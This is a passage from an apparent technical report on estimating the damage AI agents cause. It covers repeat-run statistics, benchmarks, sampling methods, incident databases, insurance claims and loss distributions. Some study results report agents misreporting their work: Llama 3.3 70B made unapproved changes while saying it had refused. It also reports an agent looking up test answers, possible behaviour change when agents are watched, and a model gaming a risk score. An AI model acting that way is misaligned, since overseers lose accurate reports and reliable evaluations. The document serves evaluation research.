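Whether an action is reversible can also depend on the system. Owiredu-Ashley's table lists adding text to a file as irreversible because AgentDojo's simulated storage keeps no earlier versions. That rating would be wrong for a system that keeps them.

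Short tests also miss losses that develop slowly. The Princeton study stopped each τ-bench task after five minutes and each GAIA task after ten, which is reasonable for a test but too soon for such losses to appear. Mao and colleagues replay future events, which captures some of the damage to software but none of people's reactions.

An agent may also behave differently if it can tell it is being tested. When the Princeton team audited its GAIA set-up, it found that file paths given to the agent contained the benchmark's name, and that in many cases the agent had gone straight to a website that listed the answers. The team fixed both problems for the final version. If an agent takes more care because it recognises a test, the measured harm rate will be too low. But an agent might also take less care because it can tell no real customer is involved.

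Sandboxes often put an agent in a dangerous situation on purpose, so their harm rates are not rates per ordinary task. Every scored run in the study by Mao and colleagues includes a false accusation. If one real task in 1,000 included one, a model that damaged its work in 60% of such cases would do so on 0.06% of all tasks. A sandbox can measure the 60%, but measuring how often false accusations occur requires records of real use.

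## Running enough repeats to catch rare damage

Language model output is partly random, so an agent can act differently each time it starts the same task from the same saved state. One clean sandbox run shows that the agent can finish the task without damage, but it is weak evidence of how often the agent does so.

### The arithmetic of clean runs

Suppose an agent does damage on a share *p* of its runs, and the runs are independent. Each run is clean with probability 1 − *p*, so the chance that *n* runs are all clean and the tester misses the damage is:

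P(no damage in *n* runs) = (1 − *p*)^*n*

Agent B, which does damage on 0.5% of tasks, would complete 100 runs without damage about 61% of the time. Setting the formula equal to 5% gives the number of runs a tester needs for a 95% chance of seeing the damage at least once.

| Share of runs with damage | Chance that one run is clean | Runs needed for a 95% chance of seeing damage |
|---|---|---|
| 16% | 84% | 18 |
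| 5% (agent A) | 95% | 59 |
| 0.5% (agent B) | 99.5% | 598 |
| 0.01% | 99.99% | 29,956 |

The same formula gives an upper bound on *p* after *n* clean runs. Solving (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05 gives a 95% upper bound of *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*). For large *n*, this is close to 3/*n* because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This approximation, called the rule of three, puts the bound at 1% after 300 clean runs and at one in 10,000 after 30,000. The 95% means that if the true rate were above the bound, fewer than one in 20 sets of *n* runs would be entirely clean.

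The bound applies only to the tasks in the test. Repeating one task 30,000 times bounds the rate for that task alone, so an operator who wants a rate for all its work has to draw the runs from its own mix of tasks.

A clean record also limits only how often failures might happen, not how much each one costs. After 30,000 clean runs, a failure that costs $1 million could still happen as often as once in 10,000 tasks, for an expected loss of up to $100 per task. Lowering that limit to $1 per task would take 3 million clean runs.

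Readers can't interpret a published zero unless they know the number of runs and how the tester chose them. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) compares zero and near-zero results from several developers. OpenAI's result came from repeated attempts at one task. Anthropic's counted challenges, with 30 attempts at each, and a Gemini report counted a challenge as solved if any of 5 to 30 attempts succeeded. "None of ten" could therefore mean ten runs, or 300 runs if it refers to ten challenges with 30 attempts each, and "0%" might be a small rate rounded down.

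### AgentRelBench

Khurdi published AgentRelBench in August 2026 to test whether the damage agents do is repeatable. Its 20 tasks use simulated customer-service and IT-management systems. The only grading method is a database comparison, in which any change the task's author did not list as permitted counts as damage.

The study covers 2,128 runs of nine models. Khurdi used four of them to develop the tasks, then pre-registered the criteria for success and failure before testing three held-out models. Khurdi later added two Claude models as an exploratory test. Each model ran most tasks eight times and some 16 or 32 times. The right-hand column below covers the board-approval task described earlier.

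| Model | Group | Tasks damaged, of 20 | Damaging runs on the approval task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Development | 7 | 1 of 8 |
| Qwen3 14B | Development | 2 | 1 of 8 |
| Mistral Small 24B | Held-out | 3 | 4 of 16 |
| Qwen3 32B | Development | 2 | 1 of 16 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Development | 2 | 12 of 16 |
| gpt-oss-120b | Held-out | 1 | 12 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Held-out | 1 | 4 of 32 |
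| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Exploratory | 1 | 1 of 16 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Exploratory | 1 | 5 of 32 |

Every model did damage on the approval task, but no model did damage on every run of any task, so running each task once can miss dangerous ones. In the development group, damage occurred in 13 pairs of model and task, and a single run of such a pair was clean 80% of the time.

The figure for the held-out models was 57.5%, but Khurdi reports it as underpowered because it is based on five pairs, below the pre-registered minimum of eight. Counting each damaging run equally, instead of each pair, lowers the figure to 49.4%.

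Even 80% is probably too low for agents in general. A pair entered the development figure only if it did damage at least once in eight runs, so no pair's miss rate could exceed 87.5%. A pair that does damage on 1% of runs would have been left out 92% of the time. But Khurdi designed most of the tasks to cause damage on some runs and not others, so the study can't show how common such damage is in ordinary work.

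The finding that no task fails every time is also less general than it sounds. One clean run is enough to prove that a particular pair doesn't always do damage. But none in five held-out pairs is a small sample, and the exact upper bound on the share of damaging pairs that always do damage is 45%. (The rule of three would give 60%, which shows how rough it is for small samples.)

More runs don't help if the grader can't detect the damage. The simulated systems had their own checks for whether the agent had met its goal. On the approval task, the held-out models did damage in 20 runs, and 18 of those passed the checks because the agent had changed something the checks didn't cover. In 12 of 16 runs, Llama 3.3 70B made an unapproved change but reported that it had refused. Khurdi had expected this to be a general pattern, but the two held-out models chosen to test it did so in only one of 16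 damaging runs, so Khurdi demoted the claim under the pre-registered criteria.

### What the capability gradient shows

The number of damaged tasks falls from 7 of 20 for the smallest model to 1 of 20 for each of the four most capable. The models also differ in family, training data and safety training, any of which could explain part of the fall. The capability ranking is approximate, and the number of damaged tasks barely changes across the middle of it. The number of runs doesn't explain the pattern, since the more capable models generally had more runs in which to do damage. Still, a task with no damage in eight runs could have a damage rate of up to 31%.

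Opus 4.6 did damage in 5 of 32 runs (about 16%) on the only task where it did any. At that rate, four runs in a row would show no damage about half the time, and a tester would need 18 runs for a 95% chance of seeing the damage at least once.

The 16% is uncertain too. The usual way to show this is the exact binomial (Clopper–Pearson) interval. Its lower limit is the damage rate at which the chance of seeing five or more damaging runs in 32 is 2.5%, and its upper limit is the rate at which the chance of seeing five or fewer is 2.5%. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) gives the lower limit for *k* events in *n* runs as a quantile of the beta distribution with parameters *k* and *n* − *k* + 1. For Opus 4.6, the interval runs from 5.3% to 32.8%, so the number of runs needed could be from 8 to about 55.

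The study has much less evidence about severity. Five tasks involve prices or costs, so the software can measure damage in dollars from the changed records. Only Llama 3.1 8B did any damage on these tasks, in one of eight runs on each of two tasks. The held-out and Claude models did none in 240 runs on the five tasks, which is still consistent with an average damage rate of about 1.25%. The severity labels also ignore the number of harmful changes. In one run, Mistral Small reassigned 189 cases it should have left alone, but the run still scored "low" because reassigning a single case is a low-severity action.

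Khurdi concludes that testing before release cannot certify an agent, and that safeguards have to check each irreversible change as the agent makes it. The data support this for audits that run each task once. At the rates recorded here, an audit with 50 runs per task would have found nearly all the damage, but it couldn't rule out damage that occurs in one run in 10,000.

### Concentrating runs on high-stakes tasks

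Running every task 30,000 times is expensive, so testers look for ways to learn more from fewer runs. The simplest is to use most of the runs on the tasks where a failure would do the most damage.

Maji and Ghose Chowdhury (2026), in *Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation*, tried this by replaying 824 recorded runs of an older model, GPT-4o, on 70 airline tasks from τ-bench. They scored each task's stakes from 1 (looking something up) to 5 (taking an irreversible action), then chose each run based on the stakes, the task's features and the failures so far. With 50 runs, they found 86% of the stakes-weighted failures they could have found with perfect foresight, compared with 25% when they spread the runs evenly. A simpler rule, which multiplied stakes by observed failure rate and favoured the tasks that scored highest, found 82%, so most of the gain doesn't need a sophisticated method.

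Some of these failures may not have caused damage, because an agent that wrongly declined a high-stakes task also scored 5. A method built to find failures also badly inflates the measured failure rate. The paper's figures imply that about 44 of the 50 chosen runs failed, compared with about 22 of 50 under even coverage.

Reweighting can correct the inflation if the tester fixes the number of runs for each type of task in advance. Suppose 5% of an operator's tasks are high-stakes, and the tester gives 500 runs to those and 500 to routine tasks. Damage occurs in ten of the high-stakes runs, at $10,000 each, and in one routine run, at $10. The raw average is about $100 per task. Weighting each group by its share of real work gives:

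0.05 × (10/500) × $10,000 + 0.95 × (1/500) × $10 ≈ $10 per task

If the tester had instead split the 1,000 runs in proportion to real use, only 50 would have been high-stakes, and there would have been about a 36% chance that all 50 were clean.

The correction assumes that the tester knows each group's share of real work and has put the dangerous tasks in the right group. The PocketOS deletion began as a routine task in a test environment, so this design might have given it very few runs. Maji and Ghose Chowdhury warn against treating a task with few runs as safe, because it is unexamined.

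### Sampling from a less safe model

Importance sampling applies the same idea to a model's outputs. The tester samples from an altered model that misbehaves more often, then gives each harmful output a smaller weight to correct for the alteration:

estimated harm rate = average of [P(output from the real model) / P(output from the altered model)] × harm

A harmful output scores 1 and any other output scores 0. If the altered model is 200 times as likely as the original to produce a particular harmful answer, that answer counts as 1/200 instead of 1.

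*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) shows that repeated sampling can reveal harmful answers that a single run misses. The study put 313 harmful requests to five small models. When Llama 3.1 8B answered each request once with its most likely wording, it gave harmful answers to 1.6% of them. After 10,000 random samples per request, it had given at least one harmful answer to 74%. More sampling also changed the ranking of the models. Llama gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5 7B at first, but to more after 1,000 samples per request.

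Importance sampling matched the brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples. It requires access to the model's weights, and it fails if the altered model it samples from rarely produces the kind of harm the real one would. Each estimate also applies only to the exact wording of a request. Rephrasing one request raised Phi-4's estimated chance of a harmful answer from 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in 1,000.

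Angell and colleagues tested only single answers. In an agent's run, the weights would multiply across turns, so a few runs with very large weights could dominate the estimate.

### Injecting faults

Some damage happens only when something else goes wrong first, such as a payment server timing out after taking the payment. Instead of waiting for such a fault, testers can cause it deliberately, which is called fault injection. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) was an early use of fault injection on language-model agents.

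Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, interrupted tool calls, repeated the requests, and counted the effects in the target system. The action took effect twice in 117 of 200 trials without safeguards against repeats, and in none of 200 trials with a full set of safeguards. The rule of three would put the remaining rate below 1.5%, but the experiment reused just 42 distinct actions, so the trials carry less information than 200 independent ones. Xu also recorded the models' responses in advance, so the experiment tested the software around the agent, not how an agent would react to the fault.

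As with the false accusations in the study by Mao and colleagues, turning a fault-injection result into damage per task requires knowing how often the fault occurs in real use, and those rates are hard to find. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues, 2026) builds a realistic mix of faults from 57,240 discussions in public software projects. The mix reflects how often people report each fault, which can differ from how often it happens. About 91% of the faults are permanent and under 1% are momentary, probably because people rarely report a fault that fixes itself. Yet momentary faults can lead an agent to try a payment twice.

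Testers can also blame the agent for something it had no way of knowing. *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) injected errors such as a tool that reports a successful flight change when the booking hasn't changed. In 44 runs, the agent relied on the false information and evidence against it appeared at some point, but the evidence came before the agent first used the information in only 17 of them. The other 27 runs may still have caused damage, but they don't show an agent ignoring evidence it already had.

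### Testing a long chain one step at a time

When damage requires several steps in a row, a tester can start the agent at each step and multiply the chances of getting through each one. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) calculate an upper limit on the chance of completing the whole chain when the agent fails every test of every step. In their example, the agent fails ten tries at each of four steps. Under their assumptions, those 40 failures limit the chance of getting through all four steps in one run to about 6 in 100,000, at 97.5% confidence. Reaching the same limit by testing the whole chain directly would take about 60,000 runs, with the agent never completing the chain.

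In real use, the agent may try again after failing. The 40 results put its chance of completing the chain below 1% for up to 169 attempts at individual steps if every failure sends it back to the start, but for only up to ten if it keeps its progress.

Multiplying the chances of error at each step gives too low a figure when the errors share a cause. An agent that has mistaken one customer for another may get every later step wrong, and the chance of all four errors is then close to the chance of the first. The calculation also assumes that no step is easier for the agent in real use than from the tester's prepared starting point, which the test does not check.

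### Forecasting rare behaviour from many samples

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) extrapolate to behaviour that never appeared in the test. A query that has produced only good answers still has some probability of producing a bad one. They estimate that probability for each test query, by sampling many answers or by calculating the probability of a particular bad answer, and extrapolate from how the highest probabilities grow with the number of queries.

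If the highest probability of the behaviour is about 10^−4 among 100 queries and 10^−3 among 1,000, the exponent has shrunk in magnitude by a quarter, from 4 to 3. The method assumes the same proportional shrinkage with each further tenfold increase, to 2.25 among 10,000 queries and about 1.7 among 100,000. The worst of 100,000 queries would then produce the behaviour about 2% of the time. In practice, Jones and colleagues fit a line to the ten highest values on the scale −log(−log *p*), an approach based on extreme value theory.

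In one set of experiments, researchers used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000. For misuse, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across a wider set of these tests, 34% of the forecasts were too low. The experiments covered requests for dangerous chemical and biological information and multiple-choice questions about actions such as seeking power. They didn't include agents using tools or forecasts of the size of a loss.

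The method assumes that the highest values keep following the line and that the test queries represent real use. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, found that both assumptions can fail. They used real user prompts marked as toxic and forecast the highest chance that a response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested. One of the larger misses was by a factor of about 60, although the forecast covered only about eight times as many prompts as the test. Forecasts are especially likely to be too low when real use includes a dangerous kind of task too rare to appear in the test, because the line then describes only the other tasks.

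Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model until its worst cases are easier to forecast. In their two main experiments, this training cut the squared forecast error by factors of 14 and about 60 and lowered the worst-case risk. But they caution that a model trained against a risk score may learn to lower the score without becoming safer, for example by leaking a password after the part of its reply that the score covers.

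## Gathering incident records and usage figures

Sandbox tests can't measure how often dangerous situations arise in real use or how much the resulting damage costs, so both figures have to come from field records. Every collection of records has its own rule for which cases to include, and these rules cause most of the problems with field data.

### Public incident databases

The AI Incident Database accepts submissions from the public and relies heavily on press reports. By September 2026 its numbering had reached at least 1697. An entry doesn't have to involve a failure by an AI system. Incident 1697, for example, concerns a Californian police officer who used a licence-plate reader system to track a woman and her romantic partners. TechRound (2026) reports a count by the news site Cybernews in which deepfakes account for 179 of the 346 cases logged in 2025, leaving at most 167 for every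 other kind of harm.

Some of the 148 entries that the AI Incident Database added between May and July 2026 concern agents. In one, advice from an internal agent at Meta allegedly exposed sensitive data to unauthorised employees. The incident is dated 18 March, so it took at least six weeks to reach the database. The headline totals don't separate agents from other AI, or cases with a dollar figure from cases without one. *75% of Businesses Report AI Failures, Breaches, and Bias* (Mills, 2026) gives a rare count of agents' actions, saying that the UK's AI Security Institute logged 19 unsanctioned ones in 2026. One of them, from April, appears to be the PocketOS deletion.

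The MIT AI Incident Tracker adds severity ratings and other labels to cases from the AI Incident Database. The ratings are probably the nearest public equivalent to the draft scale given earlier, but news stories rarely report what a repair cost, so the ratings can rank cases but don't give amounts that can be added up. MIT counted 179 incidents in 2023, 307 in 2024 and 453 in 2025. The 2025 count is 107 higher than Cybernews's. The two counts may have used different rules, but late entries could also explain some of the gap.

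The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor based on news articles, with AI-generated summaries and explanations. It calls an event an "incident" if harm has happened and a "hazard" if harm could happen. OECD entries use this label as the "severity". For a July 2026 case in which a Spanish teenager made deepfakes of nine classmates, the severity is "AI incident", which doesn't indicate how large the harm was. An entry can also cover a trend. The OECD's *AI-Powered Editing Tools Drive Surge in Insurance Fraud in the US* (2026) describes a study in which 36% of US consumers were willing to alter images or documents for an insurance claim, so that one entry could represent thousands of frauds.

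The choice of database can affect incident counts more than any real change in how often incidents happen. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) collected 1,331 incidents in which AI plausibly harmed a child or created a credible risk of harm. Of these, 1,143 came from the OECD monitor, 141 from a smaller collection called AIAAIC, and 47 from the AI Incident Database. The way the researchers handled duplicates may explain part of the 24-fold difference between the OECD monitor and the AI Incident Database, but a difference that large for one kind of harm is a good reason never to join two databases into a single trend line.

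Someone then has to turn the articles into data. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 incidents, has sensible rules for this. The coder must support every label with a word-for-word quotation from the record or its linked articles, and enter "unknown" if there isn't one. The rules exclude feared harms but include harms alleged in a lawsuit. Including alleged harms is fine for counting incidents but risky for adding up losses, because a plaintiff's demand can be many times what anyone eventually pays.

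### Court filings and company disclosures

Lawsuits usually involve a sum of money. The insurance technology firm Testudo puts the median award in settled AI lawsuits at $4 million (Reuters, 2025). By comparison, Air Canada's chatbot cost the airline C$812.02. People rarely hire lawyers over a loss that small, so the median describes disputes worth litigating and doesn't show what a typical failure costs.

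Court opinions also cover different kinds of harm than incident databases do. *Visible to the Court* (2026) compared US federal court opinions about AI with cases in the AI Incident Database. Intellectual property accounted for 28.79% of the opinions, while the nearest incident category accounted for 0.20% of incidents. Failures and limitations of AI systems made up 26.42% of incidents and had no clear counterpart among the opinions. Most accidents caused by agents presumably fall into this category, so court opinions could omit nearly all of them. Many suits also settle privately or take years to resolve.

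Even the number of lawsuits depends heavily on how an AI lawsuit is defined. Trout and colleagues cite a figure of about 800 US consumer suits over AI in 2025 alone. For their own index, they filtered a George Washington University database for generative and frontier AI and found 173 suits filed from 2023 through 2025.

*Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history* (Sellers, 2026) describes a study, reported in October 2026, that combined 713 incidents with 249 lawsuits. Businesses that deploy AI barely appeared in it. Deepfakes are mostly deliberate misuse, and copyright suits against developers are mostly about training data, so neither is a case of an agent failing at a task. Deployers' near absence from these records doesn't show that their losses are small. A company whose agent deletes a table and restores it the same afternoon has no reason to tell a journalist,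 and no one else has a loss to sue over.

Developers publish their own figures. OpenAI reports the notices it receives under the EU's Digital Services Act and the content it moderates on its own initiative. Anthropic reports banned accounts, and both companies report material they refer to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. These figures include misuse that the company stopped, and they rise when its detection improves. A policy change can also account for most of a total. When OpenAI withdrew a feature that made shared chats discoverable, the resulting bulk removal of links would have made up over 80% of its own-initiative actions for 2024, so Trout and colleagues excluded it.

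### Operators' logs and insurance claims

An operator's own log is the best source in principle, because it also records the tasks on which nothing went wrong. Xu and colleagues show what a loss record built from such logs might contain. Each record covers one customer, one type of task and one trace. It lists the value of the task, the value of the assets the agent could damage, the cost of a review that might have prevented the loss, and the expected claimable loss. The expected claimable loss relies on assumed severities. An insurer could replace these with real claims, but closed claim histories for AI agents do not yet exist.

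Logs also miss failures. Trout and colleagues point out that a failing agent often appears to run normally while producing plausible but wrong results. Failures also go unrecorded when operators don't track them. Mills reports a study by the standards body BSI in which three in four businesses had experienced an AI failure in the past year, but fewer than half had a formal process for managing incidents. "Failure" in a survey can mean something trivial, but if the result is even roughly right, the few hundred cases a year in public databases are a tiny fraction of the total.

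Insurance claims have a different advantage because somebody checked the loss before paying it, but the claims that involve AI are hard to find. In November 2026 Allianz Commercial, a large business insurer, warned that many AI losses fall under cyber, product liability, crime or directors' and officers' policies. Hinton (2026) reports in *AI Losses Are Hiding Inside Other Insurance Claims, Allianz Says* that most insurers aren't yet set up to track AI-driven claims. On current claims data, AI would not rank among the top 20 causes of loss for commercial insurers. Yet businesses ranked it second among their risks in Allianz's 2026 survey, up from tenth a year earlier.

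Allianz sorts AI losses into four types:

| Type | How AI is involved | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | The AI system's action or output is the main cause | A driver-assist system allegedly fails to detect a vehicle |
| Related | AI is a material factor in a wider business or legal problem | Investors sue over exaggerated claims about AI |
| Accelerated | AI helps someone do deliberate harm | A deepfake video call leads to a fraudulent payment |
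| Dependency | Something else fails, and reliance on AI makes it worse | An outage stops a retailer's AI-run warehouses |

Only the first type clearly covers damage caused by an agent, and it also covers much else. The fourth type could be costly as agents take over more work, but a fair comparison would also include the outages that agents shorten.

The size of the hidden losses is unknown. The press release, in LiveNews.co.nz's *Allianz* (2026), says that cases Allianz is tracking could cost the insurance industry around $100 million in total, while Hinton's article gives about $100 million for each case. Michael Daum, who heads Allianz's AI claims centre, calls the confirmed losses "almost certainly just the tip of the iceberg". Allianz sells insurance, so it has an interest in customers believing this. But it also has an unusually good view of claims, and it is plausible that losses go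 unrecorded when claims handlers have no box for AI. Relabelling old claims won't identify every such loss. Allianz's *AI Risk* describes a large grey area in which AI's involvement is difficult or even impossible to prove.

Pooling claims has worked well in medicine. After malpractice premiums rose in the 1970s, insurers and the American Society of Anesthesiologists collected closed claims in a shared file and used it to develop safer practices. Trout and colleagues report that deaths fell from about 1 in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to 1 in 100,000 in the 1990s, and that death and permanent brain damage fell from 56% of claims to 32%. Over the same period, the average payment per paid claim rose. Someone who saw only the payments would have concluded that anaesthetic accidents were getting worse, so a claims file for agents needs to record the harm as well as the amount paid.

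### What the law requires companies to report

Trout and colleagues doubt that developers will ever voluntarily report near misses that could hurt their reputations, and they cite evidence that insurers have sometimes helped clients hide damaging information. They conclude that some mandatory disclosure will probably be necessary. Three laws now require some disclosure, but their scope is fairly narrow.

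| Law | Who reports | What they report | Deadline | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Providers of systems in listed high-risk uses | Death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental-rights law, serious harm to property or the environment | 15 days at most, with shorter limits for deaths and infrastructure | EU lawmakers agreed in 2026 to delay the underlying high-risk rules to December 2027 or later |
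| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Providers of models with "systemic risk" | Serious incidents, as above | Without undue delay | Applies since August 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations | Death or injury from loss of control or from stolen or altered model weights, harm from a catastrophic risk, and some cases of a model deceiving its developer | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | In force since January 2026 |
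| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers of frontier models | Safety incidents, under definitions close to California's | 72 hours | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

California's SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The PocketOS deletion injured nobody and cost far less than $1 billion, so SB 53 would not have required a report. A coding tool isn't normally a high-risk system under the EU AI Act, so that law probably wouldn't have required one either. These laws may eventually produce a record of the very largest events, which are the ones other sources have the fewest records of. They will add very little about losses between $1,000 and $1 million, and much of what companies report in the EU will go only to regulators.

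### The incident-to-usage index

Trout and colleagues had no proper record to work from, so they built their incident-to-usage index (published in July 2026) from public data for 2023 to 2025. They rescaled each series of figures to a common starting point, normally 1 in 2023, and averaged the rescaled series.

The incident side has four series: cases in the AI Incident Database, lawsuits, OpenAI's disclosures and Anthropic's disclosures. The usage side has five: Gemini's monthly users, ChatGPT's weekly users, daily ChatGPT messages, tokens processed, and what businesses spend on access to models. Business spending counts twice, to offset the four mainly consumer series. By 2025 the incident index stood at 3.77 and the usage index at 19.26:

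3.77 / 19.26 ≈ 0.196

To check whether any one series was responsible for this fall of about 80%, Trout and colleagues recalculated the ratio without each series in turn, then without each possible pair. With one series left out, the 2025 ratio was between 11.2% and 30.9% of its 2023 level. Across both checks, the ratio fell in 44 of the 45 variants. The exception left out both the AI Incident Database and the lawsuits, and relied on company disclosures that barely cover 2023.

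The 44 out of 45 result is weaker than it sounds because the variants reuse the same few series, so they aren't 45 separate tests. Dropping a series also can't correct a bias that the remaining ones share. There are only three annual points, and Anthropic's disclosures have no usable 2023 value because the figure for banned accounts is missing and the figure for referred material is zero. The incident side of the index adds together actual harm, misuse that a company prevented and allegations in court, and no part of the index measures severity. Most of the usage figures describe consumers chatting, whereas the damage at issue here comes mainly from agents at work.

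The study's OpenAI comparison deserves more attention than the headline result because it is the only one that takes both its incident and usage figures from the same company. From 2024 to 2025, OpenAI's moderation figures grew 5.1-fold and daily ChatGPT messages grew 5.8-fold, so the ratio fell by only about 12%, while the overall index fell by an average of 56% a year. Trout and colleagues suggest that better detection at OpenAI could have hidden a larger improvement. Much of the headline 80% fall may also come from comparing unlike things.

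Under-reporting alone could explain the fall in recorded incidents per unit of use. If the true rate had stayed constant, true incidents would have grown 19.26-fold while recorded ones grew 3.77-fold. The share recorded would then have fallen by 80%, for example from 10% to 2%. A drop that large is not absurd for minor failures that stopped being news. Trout and colleagues suspect that growing under-reporting outweighs growing press attention in the AI Incident Database. They also note that company disclosures inflate the recorded count by including harm that never happened.

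The lead author, Cristian Trout, works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which insures AI agents and carried out the analysis. A falling incident rate helps make the case that agents are insurable. The report openly describes the index's faults and presents the result as the direction of change, not as an incident rate. Recorded incidents have probably fallen relative to use, but the size of the fall is much less certain, and it is unclear whether it extends to agents.

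### How an unchanged risk can look like a trend

Reporting biases can skew the figures in different directions. In this invented example, agents complete 1 million tasks a year for two years. Each year they cause 1,000 small losses of $1,000 each and ten large losses of $100,000 each, for a total of $2 million, or $2 per task.

In the first year, a public database records 1% of the small losses and half of the large ones. Large losses are more likely to be recorded because they lead to lawsuits and news stories. In the second year, journalists take more interest in agents, and the shares rise to 2% and 80%. But half of the large losses that will eventually be recorded for that year take more than a year to surface, so they are missing when an analyst downloads the data.

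| | What happened, each year | Year 1 on record | Year 2 on record today | Year 2 on record eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small losses | 1,000 | 10 | 20 | 20 |
| Large losses | 10 | 5 | 4 | 8 |
| Total loss | $2,000,000 | $510,000 | $420,000 | $820,000 |
| Mean loss | $1,980 | $34,000 | $17,500 | $29,300 |

The database leads to false conclusions about the trend, both today and a few years later. Today it shows 24 incidents instead of 15, a rise of 60%, and a mean loss that has fallen by almost half, which suggests that agents now fail more often but less badly. A few years later, once the late cases have been added, the total loss appears to have risen by 61%. The database also overstates the mean loss in every column, by a factor of up to 17, while missing more than half of the money lost.

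An analyst can estimate the total number of losses of each kind by dividing the number on record by the chance that such a loss gets reported. If small losses have a 1% chance of being reported, ten on record imply about 1,000. Researchers can estimate that chance if a few operators let them compare complete logs with the public databases. A weaker method is to compare two public databases. If one has 100 cases, the other has 50 and ten appear in both, then the first contains a fifth of the second's cases. That suggests it contains about a fifth of all cases, so there are about 500 overall. This assumes the databases collect cases independently. If both draw on the same newspapers, they share more cases than independent databases would, and the estimate is too low.

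Insurers estimate late claims from how earlier years developed. If only half of the large losses from past years had surfaced by the same age, insurers double the current figure. Agents have almost no such history yet, and the pattern might not hold from one generation to the next, because new kinds of tasks can lead to slower lawsuits. The fixed reporting window described earlier is safer for comparing generations.

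### A minimum incident record

Trout and colleagues list what a shared database should hold, including the type of system, the kind of harm, estimated losses, root causes and forensic data such as tool-call logs. Measuring damage per task requires some more detail, so the version below adds the distinctions from earlier sections to their list.

| Field | What to enter |
|---|---|
| Dates | When the agent acted, when someone noticed, when the report arrived, and when anyone revised it |
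| System | Model and version, tools, permissions, and the safeguards switched on |
| Task | Type of work, the time a person would need, and whether it was a test or live use |
| Event | What the agent did, with the trace or a quotation as evidence |
| Role of AI | The agent's own failure, deliberate misuse, or reliance on AI during another failure |
| Status | Alleged, confirmed or near miss |
| Money | Amount or range, who bore it, what they recovered, and how much was a transfer |
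| Other harm | Deaths, injuries and privacy breaches, as separate counts |
| Severity | Actual and potential levels, each with a date and the rater's reason |
| Recovery | Length of the outage, work lost, and anything nobody could restore |
| Links | Identifiers for the same event in other databases, lawsuits and insurance claims |

An "unknown" must never be counted as zero in a total. Links between records of the same dispute are also important because they help prevent double counting. Even in the George Washington University database of 415 lawsuits, Trout and colleagues found four disputes entered twice. Entering a single $50 million dispute twice would distort total losses far more than those four duplicates distort the number of cases.

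Incident records can't supply the denominator for a failure rate, so the operator also needs a table of how many tasks the agent attempted each month, split by task type, model version and permission level. This table takes little effort to keep and reveals nothing embarrassing, but it is almost impossible to reconstruct two years later. An operator that can record only a few columns would do best to start with the task counts, model version, date and dollar amount.

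## Estimating the mean when a few losses dominate

When losses are heavy-tailed, the average of an operator's recorded losses depends mainly on whether the record includes one of the rare, very large losses yet, and it can be far from the true mean even after thousands of losses.

### The Pareto distribution and the tail index

The usual model of a heavy tail is the Pareto distribution, which Chen and Wang (2024), in *Infinite-mean models in risk management*, define by a minimum loss θ and a tail index α. The chance that a loss exceeds some larger amount *x* is:

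P(loss > *x*) = (θ/*x*)^α

With θ = $1,000 and α = 1.2, a loss has a 6.3% chance of exceeding $10,000 and a 0.4% chance of exceeding $100,000. Each tenfold increase in the amount divides the chance by about 16. With α = 2, the same increase would divide the chance by 100, so a lower index means a heavier tail.

The mean is αθ/(α − 1) if α is above 1, and infinite otherwise. Real losses are finite, but under a model with an infinite mean, the sample average keeps rising as the sample grows instead of settling. With α = 0.7, collecting ten times as many losses typically makes the average about 2.7 times as high. The variance, which measures the spread around the mean, is finite only if α is above 2. Textbook margins of error assume a finite variance, so they are unreliable when α is 2 or below.

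In a Pareto distribution, the worst share *p* of losses makes up *p*^(1 − 1/α) of the total. With α = 1.2, the worst 1% make up 0.01^(1/6), or about 46%. The typical error of the sample mean shrinks with the same exponent, in proportion to *n*^(−1/6), where *n* is the number of losses. Halving the error therefore takes 2^6, or 64, times as much data. With a finite variance, it would take four times as much.

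The main alternative to the Pareto is the lognormal distribution, in which the logarithms of the losses follow a normal distribution. A lognormal can have a long tail, but its mean and variance are always finite. The table below compares the Pareto just described with a lognormal chosen to match it at two points.

| Share of losses that are larger | Pareto, α = 1.2 | Lognormal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | $6,800 | $6,800 |
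| 1 in 100 | $46,400 | $46,400 |
| 1 in 10,000 | $2.2 million | $600,000 |
| 1 in a million | $100 million | $4 million |

Someone looking at the worst tenth of a few hundred losses could hardly tell these Pareto and lognormal distributions apart. Yet their one-in-a-million losses differ by a factor of 25, and the mean is $6,000 for the Pareto and about $3,500 for the lognormal.

### A successor that fails half as often

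Suppose an old agent has a damaging failure on 1% of tasks, with losses that follow the Pareto distribution above. Its successor fails half as often, but its losses have a slightly heavier tail.

| | Old agent | Successor |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks with a damaging failure | 1% | 0.5% |
| Minimum loss | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Tail index α | 1.2 | 1.05 |
| Median loss | $1,780 | $1,940 |
| Mean loss | $6,000 | $21,000 |
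| Expected loss per task | $60 | $105 |

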